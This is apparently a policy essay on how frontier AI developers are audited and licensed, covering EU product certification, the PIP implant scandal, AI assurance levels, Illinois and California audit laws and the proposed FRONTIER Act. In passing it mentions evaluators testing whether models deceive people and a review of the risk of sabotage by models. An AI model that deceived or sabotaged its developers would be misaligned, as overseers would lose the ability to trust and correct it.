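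### How Europe certifies products

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a risky product must show that it meets the legal requirements before selling it. For many such products, the manufacturer can simply declare this. For riskier ones, such as implants, it must hire a *notified body*, an organisation, often a private company, that assesses the product or the factory and issues a certificate. These organisations are called notified bodies because a national authority decides which ones are fit to do this work and notifies the European Commission of them. Other officials, the market surveillance authorities, can test products already on sale and order them off the market.

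A medical device manufacturer in the EU chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its product, and can pick one in any of some thirty countries. In 2012, British journalists posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant and found notified bodies willing to help get it approved.

Regulation 765/2008, which has applied since January 2010, adds another kind of checker, a single national *accreditation body* in each country that examines whether certifiers are competent and impartial. It must not make a profit, sell certification, or compete with the accreditation bodies of other countries. These bodies evaluate one another under an association called European co-operation for Accreditation, and the results are public. If a body passes, authorities elsewhere in Europe must accept its accreditations. If it failed, the standing of every certifier it had accredited would be in doubt.

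Peer review among accreditors therefore also relies on members checking one another, but it differs from the peer review that passed Arthur Andersen. The members don't compete for customers, and each government has some interest in whether its neighbours' certificates are reliable, because products certified there are sold at home. However, failing a fellow accreditor would disrupt a whole country's industry, so evaluators may prefer to ask for improvements. They also examine procedures and watch assessors at work, which can show that a certifier is well organised but not that its certificates are true. Nobody seems to have tested the system by repeating a random sample of the certifiers' work, as Duflo and colleagues did with the auditors.

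### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made silicone breast implants, for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. Its notified body, the organization responsible for checking its compliance with EU rules, was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company with ample expertise. TÜV examined PIP's design documents and regularly inspected its quality system, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came.

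French health inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A French court sent PIP's founder to prison, but the company was bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV.

One of them, a German patient named Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records. The body had to take whatever steps were necessary only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. An inspector who announces every visit and checks only what the company shows him is unlikely to find such evidence. In separate proceedings in 2021, a Paris appeal court held that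 TÜV had been negligent.

PIP is not a fair test of peer review among accreditors, which had barely begun under the new regulation. The authority that appoints a notified body for medical devices also assesses it directly and need not rely on accreditation. The failure happened between the notified body and the factory, and even a perfect accreditor might not have prevented it. Someone checking whether TÜV followed the rules would not fault it for making no surprise visits if the rules did not require them.

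The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it assesses a notified body, so a lenient country can no longer approve one unobserved. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Because the rules were stricter, many bodies dropped out or took years to qualify. Manufacturers had to queue for certificates, and the EU postponed its deadlines to avoid shortages of devices.

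### What made a checker honest, and how AI differs

Formal independence was not enough in these cases. The PCAOB had it, and its inspection plans still leaked. The colleges in Gujarat had a simpler protection, because nobody they visited could give them work. An oversight body for AI auditors would find this hard to copy, because most people who understand frontier models work for a few developers or hope to.

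Surprise also mattered. The auditors in Gujarat knew that somebody would repeat one reading in five, but not which one. KPMG improperly obtained advance word of which of its audits the regulator would inspect, and TÜV told the company when its inspectors would visit. The checkers who did well also directly examined what they were checking, such as the smoke or the silicone, while those who failed had mostly read documents that the company had prepared.

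Some of this transfers easily to AI. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on it. That would catch an evaluator who invented results, but it would not show whether the tests were any good. In Gujarat, everyone knew which readings were violations because the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. There is no agreed limit on how close a model may come to helping someone make a nerve agent, so two honest teams with the same test results could disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

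| | What a second checker can examine | Roughly how many are under audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution | The same emissions, days later | 473 plants in the experiment |
| US company accounts | The auditor's files, and later corrections to the accounts | Thousands of companies |
| EU medical devices | Samples from the factory, and failures in patients | Thousands of manufacturers |
| Frontier AI | The stored model, test results and internal records | A handful of developers |

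The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder to keep their auditors independent. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one plant as a client could find another, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI may have three clients, and losing one would be a disaster. Random assignment also protects independence less when there are so few developers, since an auditor who is harsh this year can expect to be assigned to the same developer again quite soon.

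Auditors are easier to check when there are few audits. The PCAOB inspects only a sample, which is why its lists of upcoming inspections were worth stealing. A body with five or ten AI audits a year to review could review all of them in full, so there would be no list to steal. In the nine American and European industries that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where a few companies dominated and mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, as in aviation. The comparison shows that governments have usually been unwilling to leave such industries to auditors hired by the companies, but not that public auditing worked better there.

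Both scandals came to light through people outside the official chain of checkers. In one case, surgeons reported ruptured implants; in the other, the source was a partner at KPMG, the guilty firm. A dangerous flaw in an AI model may cause no visible harm until somebody exploits it, so early warning would have to come from people like the KPMG partner, who work at the developer or its auditor and understand what they have seen.

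## Who audits frontier AI developers, and who checks those auditors

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time for the organisations that specialise in checking frontier AI from outside. METR, a non-profit that tests models and has reviewed developers' risk assessments, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Nearly all of this work is testing models, and hardly anyone has yet audited a whole company.

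### Testing a model and auditing a company

Besides evaluators and outside auditors, internal auditors and compliance reviewers can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An internal auditor works for the developer, but not for the team that built the model. A compliance reviewer comes from outside the company and checks only whether it followed the framework. An auditor of the whole company also asks what other models it has, whether its safeguards are good enough, and how easily someone could steal a model.

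| | Who does it in late 2026 | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A few specialist organisations and government institutes | Donors, taxpayers or the developer | The developer | Whoever the private contract names, often the developer |
| Internal audit | The developer's employees | The developer | The developer's managers | The developer |
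| Compliance review | Outsiders, for developers that have promised one | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The last row will change in 2028, when Illinois will require large developers to give an outside auditor access to their records and publish a redacted report. Full company audits have no row because, according to Brundage and colleagues, nobody was doing them in the necessary depth at the end of 2025. In October 2026, Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* still described the new state laws as groundwork.

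Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Those with early access usually get a few weeks at most, and often only days. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate the earlier results. Their contracts with evaluators are confidential, so outsiders rarely know what an evaluator was not allowed to see.

Even a perfect test of one model can mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models, and its staff may use one with fewer safeguards than the version it sells. The developer may also loosen a safety filter after the evaluator leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making.

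Another weakness of compliance reviews is that a developer can pass one with a framework too weak to control the risks. For example, a developer that promises only to withhold any model that can build a nerve-agent factory unaided could comply for years without protecting anybody. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) distinguishes these reviews from *adequacy reviews*, which examine whether the framework and the company's way of applying it are enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to compliance reviews. The Illinois audit is also mostly a compliance review. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties to publish a framework covering ten subjects and follow it, but need not say whether the framework is strict enough.

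### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide company audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The levels differ, for example, in whether the auditor would find out that the developer had secretly trained an extra model.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. It gets several versions of the model and can switch off the safety filters, but for most facts about the company it relies on written statements from staff. The auditor would probably not discover the secret model. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first such audits.

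An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, reads records of release decisions, interviews staff in several departments, and confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and a habit of reporting only flattering results. The auditor also sees records of how the company used its computers, but a determined developer could still hide a training run. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more.

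At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and may examine anything, including the model's internal workings. Continuous accounting of the developer's computing should reveal any large hidden training run, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, which is for cases where someone might tamper with it, auditors inspect hardware, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report secret computing, while several independent teams check the same facts. The evidence is meant to satisfy even rival governments, such as those of the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

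Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might mean any that had a system within three months of the best during the past year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027, but only with heavy investment.

Only AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. The scheme's rules on independence are weakest at AAL-1, where the auditor depends most on what the developer tells it. This is understandable, since a three-week test can't support an elaborate funding system, but readers of an AAL-1 report must trust both the developer's statements and an auditor the developer may be paying.

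### Whether enough auditors exist

The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. It entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs. That access could support an AAL-2 audit, but an auditor could probably also comply with the Act without rerunning any tests.

If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, a developer that skips it saves as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so a company that cared only about that saving would skip the audit unless it was certain to be fined. But a missing audit is very easy to notice, because the developer has to publish the report on its website, and $1 million is little to a company with over $500 million in revenue. A shallow audit is probably the bigger danger because it is harder to notice.

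NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit requirement was impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The bill's sponsor, Didech, pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms as possible auditors, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The industry was divided over the bill, which OpenAI endorsed.

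NetChoice was right about the standards. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, say that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria. But "impossible" is too strong. An accounting firm knows how to establish whether an executive approved a release, and a specialist non-profit knows how to test a model, so one could hire the other. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, has also published a first standard, AEF-1, covering issues such as access and conflicts of interest.

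The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, does not plan to meet much of this demand. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that will run some pilot audits. A shortage can also give developers an excuse, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo outside evaluation only if they can find a qualified evaluator.

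### The proposed auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new body would be a non-profit so that it could pay higher salaries than a government department. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could revoke accreditation, impose fines and refer serious cases to the authorities.

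To ensure that this body uses its powers, Brundage and colleagues rely mostly on safeguards against bias. The body would have several sources of money and publish its rules on conflicts of interest. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board's seats, and several governments could appoint and remove board members. These safeguards would make it harder for a company or a single government to control the body. They would do less about a board that is merely timid or slow, because the proposal includes no penalty for failing to act against a bad auditor.

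Giving several governments the power to dismiss an idle board could even make inaction more likely. Voters know whom to blame if only their government can dismiss it, but when several governments share the power, each may wait for the others to act, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

Having so few auditors would also make it hard to use the strongest punishment, which is striking a firm off. Suppose four accredited firms audit eight developers, two each. If the accrediting body strikes off one firm, the other three must take on a third more work between them at once, or some developers will have no lawful auditor. Fining a firm or banning individual auditors would be easier.

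A better reason to expect action is that outsiders might notice and complain. Brundage and colleagues want watchdogs to report at least quarterly on the quality of audits, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Insurers also have a financial reason to object to lax auditors and to a body that tolerates them, because an insurer that covers a developer on the basis of a clean audit loses money if the audit was wrong. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance is better suited to everyday losses from using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, the risks that most need an outside check.

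California has enacted a similar but more modest arrangement. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, but the agency can choose whether to investigate. It may also remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law is stricter about accountants. If the agency finds that one has broken the rules, it must tell the state's accountancy board, which must investigate and report back but need not punish anyone.

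### Other ways to arrange the checking

Internal auditors have a large advantage over outsiders because they work at the company all year and see decisions that an outsider would not know to ask about. But the company they audit also employs them, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to give outsiders much assurance by itself. Internal audit would be more useful if the auditors reported to independent directors and an outside auditor could read everything they wrote.

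Governments could do the audits themselves. In a 2024 comparison of industries by Stein and colleagues, they did so more often in the concentrated, dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, and that one institution should not hold too much power over AI. The argument about power is strong, but the one about expertise is less convincing, because the UK institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees. Its yearly budget would pay for well over a hundred AAL-1 audits at the estimated prices. British and American government testers have also found faults that developers fixed before release. These testers don't rely on developers' fees, but they need developers' consent because participation is voluntary.

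In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended accrediting auditors, disclosing key findings so that other experts can review them, and involving the people a system is most likely to harm. Any competent reader could then expose an auditor who approves a bad system. Public scrutiny works well for hiring software, where rejected applicants have a reason to complain and the evidence is fairly safe to publish. It would be much harder for a test of whether a model helps to make a virus, because the findings might help someone make one.

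### What binds an evaluator

Evaluators have duties too, but the sanctions behind them are uneven.

| Duty | Where it comes from | What can happen to an evaluator that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the developer's secrets | Contract, already in force | The developer ends its access, and may sue |
| Avoid or disclose conflicts of interest | AEF-1, which is voluntary; Illinois from 2028; California from 2029 | Loss of reputation now; removal from California's registry later |
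| Report accurately | Professional standards; Illinois from 2028 | No fine under the Illinois Act, but perhaps a lawsuit under other law |

The best-enforced duty in December 2026 is therefore the one that protects the developer. Illinois's independence rules will do little to change this. They forbid a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. But both the prohibitions and the fines apply to the developer.

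Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid in such a small field. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many. Many of the best experts also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose their shares. An early draft of the California law banned auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

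A report that wrongly clears a developer mostly hurts people who have no contract with the evaluator. They could try to sue, as women with PIP implants sued TÜV, but they would first need to know that the report was false. The developer, which has lawyers and a contract, is the one hurt by an honest but unfavorable report. An evaluator that thinks only about lawsuits therefore has reason to be lenient or to avoid the riskiest models altogether. Illinois will at least require the lead auditor to sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results.

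Evaluators have little special protection when their findings are unfavourable to a developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, which would legally protect honest testing that follows agreed practices. They would make it conditional, because blanket protection could leave nobody liable for a disaster that an auditor carelessly missed. Developers could immediately promise not to retaliate, but such a promise helps only if an evaluator can enforce it. California's new law will stop a registered auditor from punishing its own employees for whistleblowing, but it doesn't protect the auditor from retaliation by a developer.

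### When bad news costs the evaluator its access

Suppose an evaluator finds, four days before a model's release, that the model will help plan an attack on a power grid if the user phrases the request in a certain way. The evaluator's contract forbids publishing without the developer's permission and lets the developer end access at any time.

An evaluator that finds a problem should tell the developer first, and often that will be enough. But if the developer disagrees and releases the model anyway, the evaluator can publish its findings and lose access to this model and every later one, or it can keep quiet and carry on testing. It may choose to keep quiet because it sincerely believes it will prevent more harm by continuing to test models. Even a non-profit that takes no money from the developer faces this pressure, because it still needs access.

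The Illinois Act will help only partly. From 2028, a developer that locks out its auditor will still have to get an audit for that year, and whoever does it must be given the necessary materials. But the duty to publish starts only when the developer receives the report. A developer that expected an unfavourable report could apparently dismiss the auditor a week before receiving it and hire another, and the Act does not expressly require it to tell anyone why. If a developer voluntarily invites evaluators, the Act requires it to summarise how far they were involved but does not protect their access.

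Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an *adverse inference* when a company refuses access without a good reason, meaning that they should assume the missing evidence is bad. The public could do the same if developers had to announce whenever they cut an evaluator off. Suppose one evaluation in ten finds a serious fault that the developer won't fix. Developers then cut off 80% of the evaluators who found one, and 5% of the others for innocent reasons. The probability that a cut-off evaluator had found a serious fault is

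(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

An announcement would therefore raise a customer's estimate of the danger from 10% to 64% without revealing any secret. A developer that expected this reaction would think harder before ending access. It might also choose gentler evaluators from the start, so the rule would work best if someone else chose the evaluators.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

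Developers object, with reason, that deep access could expose their trade secrets and make their models easier to steal. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and every auditor with a copy would be another target. An auditor who works for several rivals might also carry ideas from one to another.

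But few audit tasks require a copy of the model. An auditor can learn from emails and an interview whether an executive read the test results. For deeper tests, auditors can work on the developer's premises and machines, much as companies let outsiders examine confidential records before a merger. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software that hides each side's material from the other during a test, though only on small systems not in commercial use. The Illinois Act addresses the objection by allowing developers to insist on review at their own offices and to restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers.

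These precautions protect secrets, but they also make the auditor harder to check. The developer chooses what to redact before it sends the report to the attorney general, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that gives the state an explicit right to the full version. The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect legitimate secrets or obey the law, but the attorney general cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a broken commitment. When METR reviewed the Anthropic report, it read the unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois could require its auditors to do the same.

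The PCAOB's inspectors judge an audit largely by reading the auditor's files, but an auditor of an AI developer who is not allowed to take notes or keep papers will leave them little to read. The Illinois Act requires the developer to keep the full report, but not the evidence behind it. Unless somebody keeps that evidence, an "auditor of auditors" would have to rely on the auditor's own account of what it saw. A developer could store the auditor's working papers on its premises in a sealed archive that inspectors could open but the developer's managers could not.

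## Licences for frontier training and for the bodies that verify it

Where the law relies on fines, an official who ignores a breach lets the developer carry on, and the people the model endangers may never hear about it. If the developer instead needs a licence, it has to wait until an official acts on its application. Each day of delay costs it money, and it has lawyers and lobbyists to press its case, so it will usually try to make the official act.

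A company applying for a licence only wants the officer to approve its application. It will complain if she is slow, but not if she approves applications without reading them. Licensing therefore reduces the risk that officials will do nothing, but increases the risk that they will be careless.

Blocking models also costs money. Suppose fifty models are waiting for a licence and one of them would do $1 billion of damage. If each month of waiting costs $50 million per harmless model, issuing no licences for a month costs about $2.5 billion and holds back $1 billion of damage. If the dangerous model could do $100 billion of damage, the same delay would cost far less than the damage it held back.

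An official still has to stop a company that trains without a licence, and that official can fail to act, like any other. But a licence requirement makes the case easier to prove. A prosecutor need only show that the training run exceeded the threshold and that the company had no licence, whereas a case about a broken safety framework could involve months of argument over what the framework meant.

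### Training runs, deployments, developers and verifiers

A legislature can require a licence for several different things, and an idle authority has a different effect in each case.

| What needs a licence | If the authority never grants one | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | No run above the threshold is lawful | A company trains in secret |
| A deployment | Customers cannot lawfully get the model | Staff use it inside the company, or thieves copy it |
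| A developer | The company cannot lawfully work on frontier models | A company with a licence becomes careless |
| A verifier | Nobody can lawfully sell verification | Developers carry on unverified, unless the law also stops them |

An official who licenses a training run has to decide before the model exists, so she can review the developer's security and testing plans but can't test the model. At deployment there is a model to test, but the company's own staff may have been using it for months. A licence for the developer covers both stages, but revoking it would shut down all of the company's frontier work, so the authority will hesitate to do it.

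If verifiers need a licence and the authority never issues one, no verifier can operate. The effect on developers depends on a separate rule. If developers need a verifier's approval to deploy, they have to wait until the authority licenses one. But if they only have to hire a licensed verifier once one exists, they can deploy without verification in the meantime.

### Bills that would make models wait

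*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an early and influential case for licensing. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might need to license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development.

Later that year the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body should license the developers of advanced models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was milder. It would forbid a developer to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but deployment would not depend on the results. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

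A newer bill comes closer to requiring approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it, and generally carry out the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days for its review, and possibly 30 more. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model.

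This deadline protects developers from an idle agency, but it removes the main advantage of a licence, because an agency with too few testers would permit models it had never examined. A developer with something to hide might benefit from applying when the testers were busiest.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. If Congress never created the agency, frontier AI development in the United States would stay paused. The Trump administration has so far avoided compulsory approval. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models and, as MeriTalk notes, expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

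Neel Guha and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in a 2024 article on the main proposals for regulating AI. A licensing official has to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, and they doubted that anyone had tests good enough for this. They also worried that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. The doubt about tests seems to me harder to answer, because it applies to anyone who has to certify that a model is safe, inside or outside government.

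### From licensed models to licensed verifiers

Private verifiers at least allow several groups to try different tests. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would set the objectives and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet them.

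The government would not have to keep detailed technical rules up to date, and the private regulators could pay enough to hire experts. But competition between regulators only improves safety if developers want strict ones, and they might well prefer lenient ones. When Bova and colleagues simulated such a market, private regulators often did poor work unless the government could find out which of them had missed unsafe companies.

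Congress is now considering a version of this idea. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft is nearly 270 pages long and covers subjects ranging from AI safety to workforce statistics. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute, with $100 million a year authorised for three years. According to King, more than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the draft's limits on state AI laws.

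On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate and much revised bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It relies on *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license to assess frontier developers.

The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

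- Any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys, and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large* developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must also register, follow a published safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
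- A *very large* developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an IVO.

King, who supports the bill, points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds. A start-up that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, without a framework or an auditor. He also objects that the Under Secretary can raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

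### The FRONTIER Act, link by link

The bill combines firm duties with powers that officials are free not to use.

| Link | Who must act | Who merely may act | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large developers | Attorneys general may sue | An unregistered company carries on |
| Yearly audit | Large developers and their auditors | Attorneys general may sue | The missing report is obvious but costs nothing |
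| Licensing IVOs | The Under Secretary | Private bodies may apply | No developer has to hire an IVO |
| Assessment | The IVO, at least every six months | The Under Secretary may order a repeat | Weak work goes unnoticed |
| Revoking an IVO's licence | The Under Secretary, after certain findings | Anyone may complain | A bad IVO keeps its clients |
| Referral of imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO, within 72 hours | Nobody else has to refer | The IVO may lose its licence |
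| Emergency order | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | The model stays in use |
| Report on IVOs' independence | Congress's audit office, every year | Congress may respond | Nothing changes |

Registration is the bill's closest equivalent to a training licence. As in Illinois, a large developer must keep a disclosure statement on file, and the Under Secretary has no express power to refuse a proper one. The specific penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions. A general clause allows up to $1 million a day for violations of the same section, and an attorney general would presumably argue that it applies here too.

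The yearly audit closely resembles the Illinois one, and the auditor needs no licence. But the penalties are much heavier because each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost $365 million. State attorneys general who opt in may also sue, so a developer cannot count on one federal official failing to act. However, a slow federal case could delay the states, because a state's case has to wait while the US attorney general pursues the same violations.

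#### Getting an IVO and keeping it honest

The Under Secretary must write the licensing rules within 180 days. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so the duty never takes effect if no such IVO is licensed.

Even a conscientious Under Secretary could leave the largest developers with only the yearly compliance audit. To grant a licence, she must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. If she shares the doubts of Guha and colleagues, she may conclude that no applicant can promise this and refuse every licence.

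Unlike a compliance auditor, an IVO has to judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If an IVO put the chance at 10%, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet distinguish those two probabilities with much confidence.

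The rules on evidence are better than those in Illinois. The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must report any material limits on what it could see. Both must keep the supporting materials for five years, and the Under Secretary can read them on request. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment to check the findings, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The repeats in Gujarat were routine, however, and the Under Secretary might never order one.

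If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to explain what it intends to do. The IVO then has another week to give an opinion on the developer's answer, and the Under Secretary must have the results within 30 days of the original report. The bill has no express penalty for a developer that rejects the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules must cover circumstances that require corrective action, and those rules might fill the gap.

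The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, so the threat of losing its licence is an important check on the IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that the IVO's plan was materially misleading, that its methods are obsolete, or that it has seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or breached its other duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified fails to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

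That exception gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, since a warning on file could save its licence. It might also lead a cautious IVO to list every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

Revocation is a weaker threat when an IVO has few clients. Suppose it has *n* equally valuable clients and would lose one by writing an honest but damaging report. A lenient report keeps that client, but brings a probability *p* of revocation, which would lose all *n*. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if

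*p* > 1/*n*.

An IVO with five clients would give up one contract to protect its licence only if it put the chance of revocation above one in five. With two clients, the chance would have to be above one in two, and with a single client, even certain revocation would be no worse than losing the contract. Few companies meet the very large threshold, so many IVOs would probably have only one or two clients.

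The bill sets no fine for an IVO that misrepresents its findings, though other federal law may punish lying to an official. It also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence over their breast implants would have had no case under such a rule. But without some protection, few firms might be willing to assess a model that could cause a billion-dollar disaster.

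#### Stopping a dangerous model

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so a reluctant IVO could delay the referral by continuing to deliberate. The Secretary then only has to consider the matter, and the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

If the Secretary does act, a provisional order comes first and can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. An emergency order therefore has the opposite default from a licence, because the model returns to use if the Secretary does nothing. Keeping it out of use for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

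The timetable leaves little room for mistakes. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A Secretary who misses the deadline cannot issue a final order without a new provisional one, which requires materially different facts. These limits protect developers from endless temporary bans, but they could also let a dangerous model back into use because of a week's delay.

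Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The US attorney general may take a violator to court, and the court must order compliance if the attorney general proves the violation. Developers can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but until an order is final they can challenge it only on constitutional grounds. The bill creates no corresponding way to challenge a Secretary who refuses to issue an order.

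No other federal official can act in the Secretary's place, because the bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary is therefore the last enforcer for the most serious danger the bill covers. Congress would learn of every emergency order within three days, but nobody would have to tell it when the Secretary turned down a referral. Requiring the Secretary to report refusals would take little work and would at least let a committee ask for the reasons.

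Congress would get better information about the IVOs themselves, because its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on their number and their independence from the AI industry. The office's head serves a 15-year term, and the Secretary of Commerce cannot dismiss him. The office could expose a captured IVO or a negligent Under Secretary, but it could not revoke a licence.

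### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation provides evidence of what happens when a licensing authority delegates its checks. An American airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers, so a new design cannot enter service if the FAA does nothing. But the FAA has long let some of the manufacturer's own employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that supervised them had a little over 40 staff.

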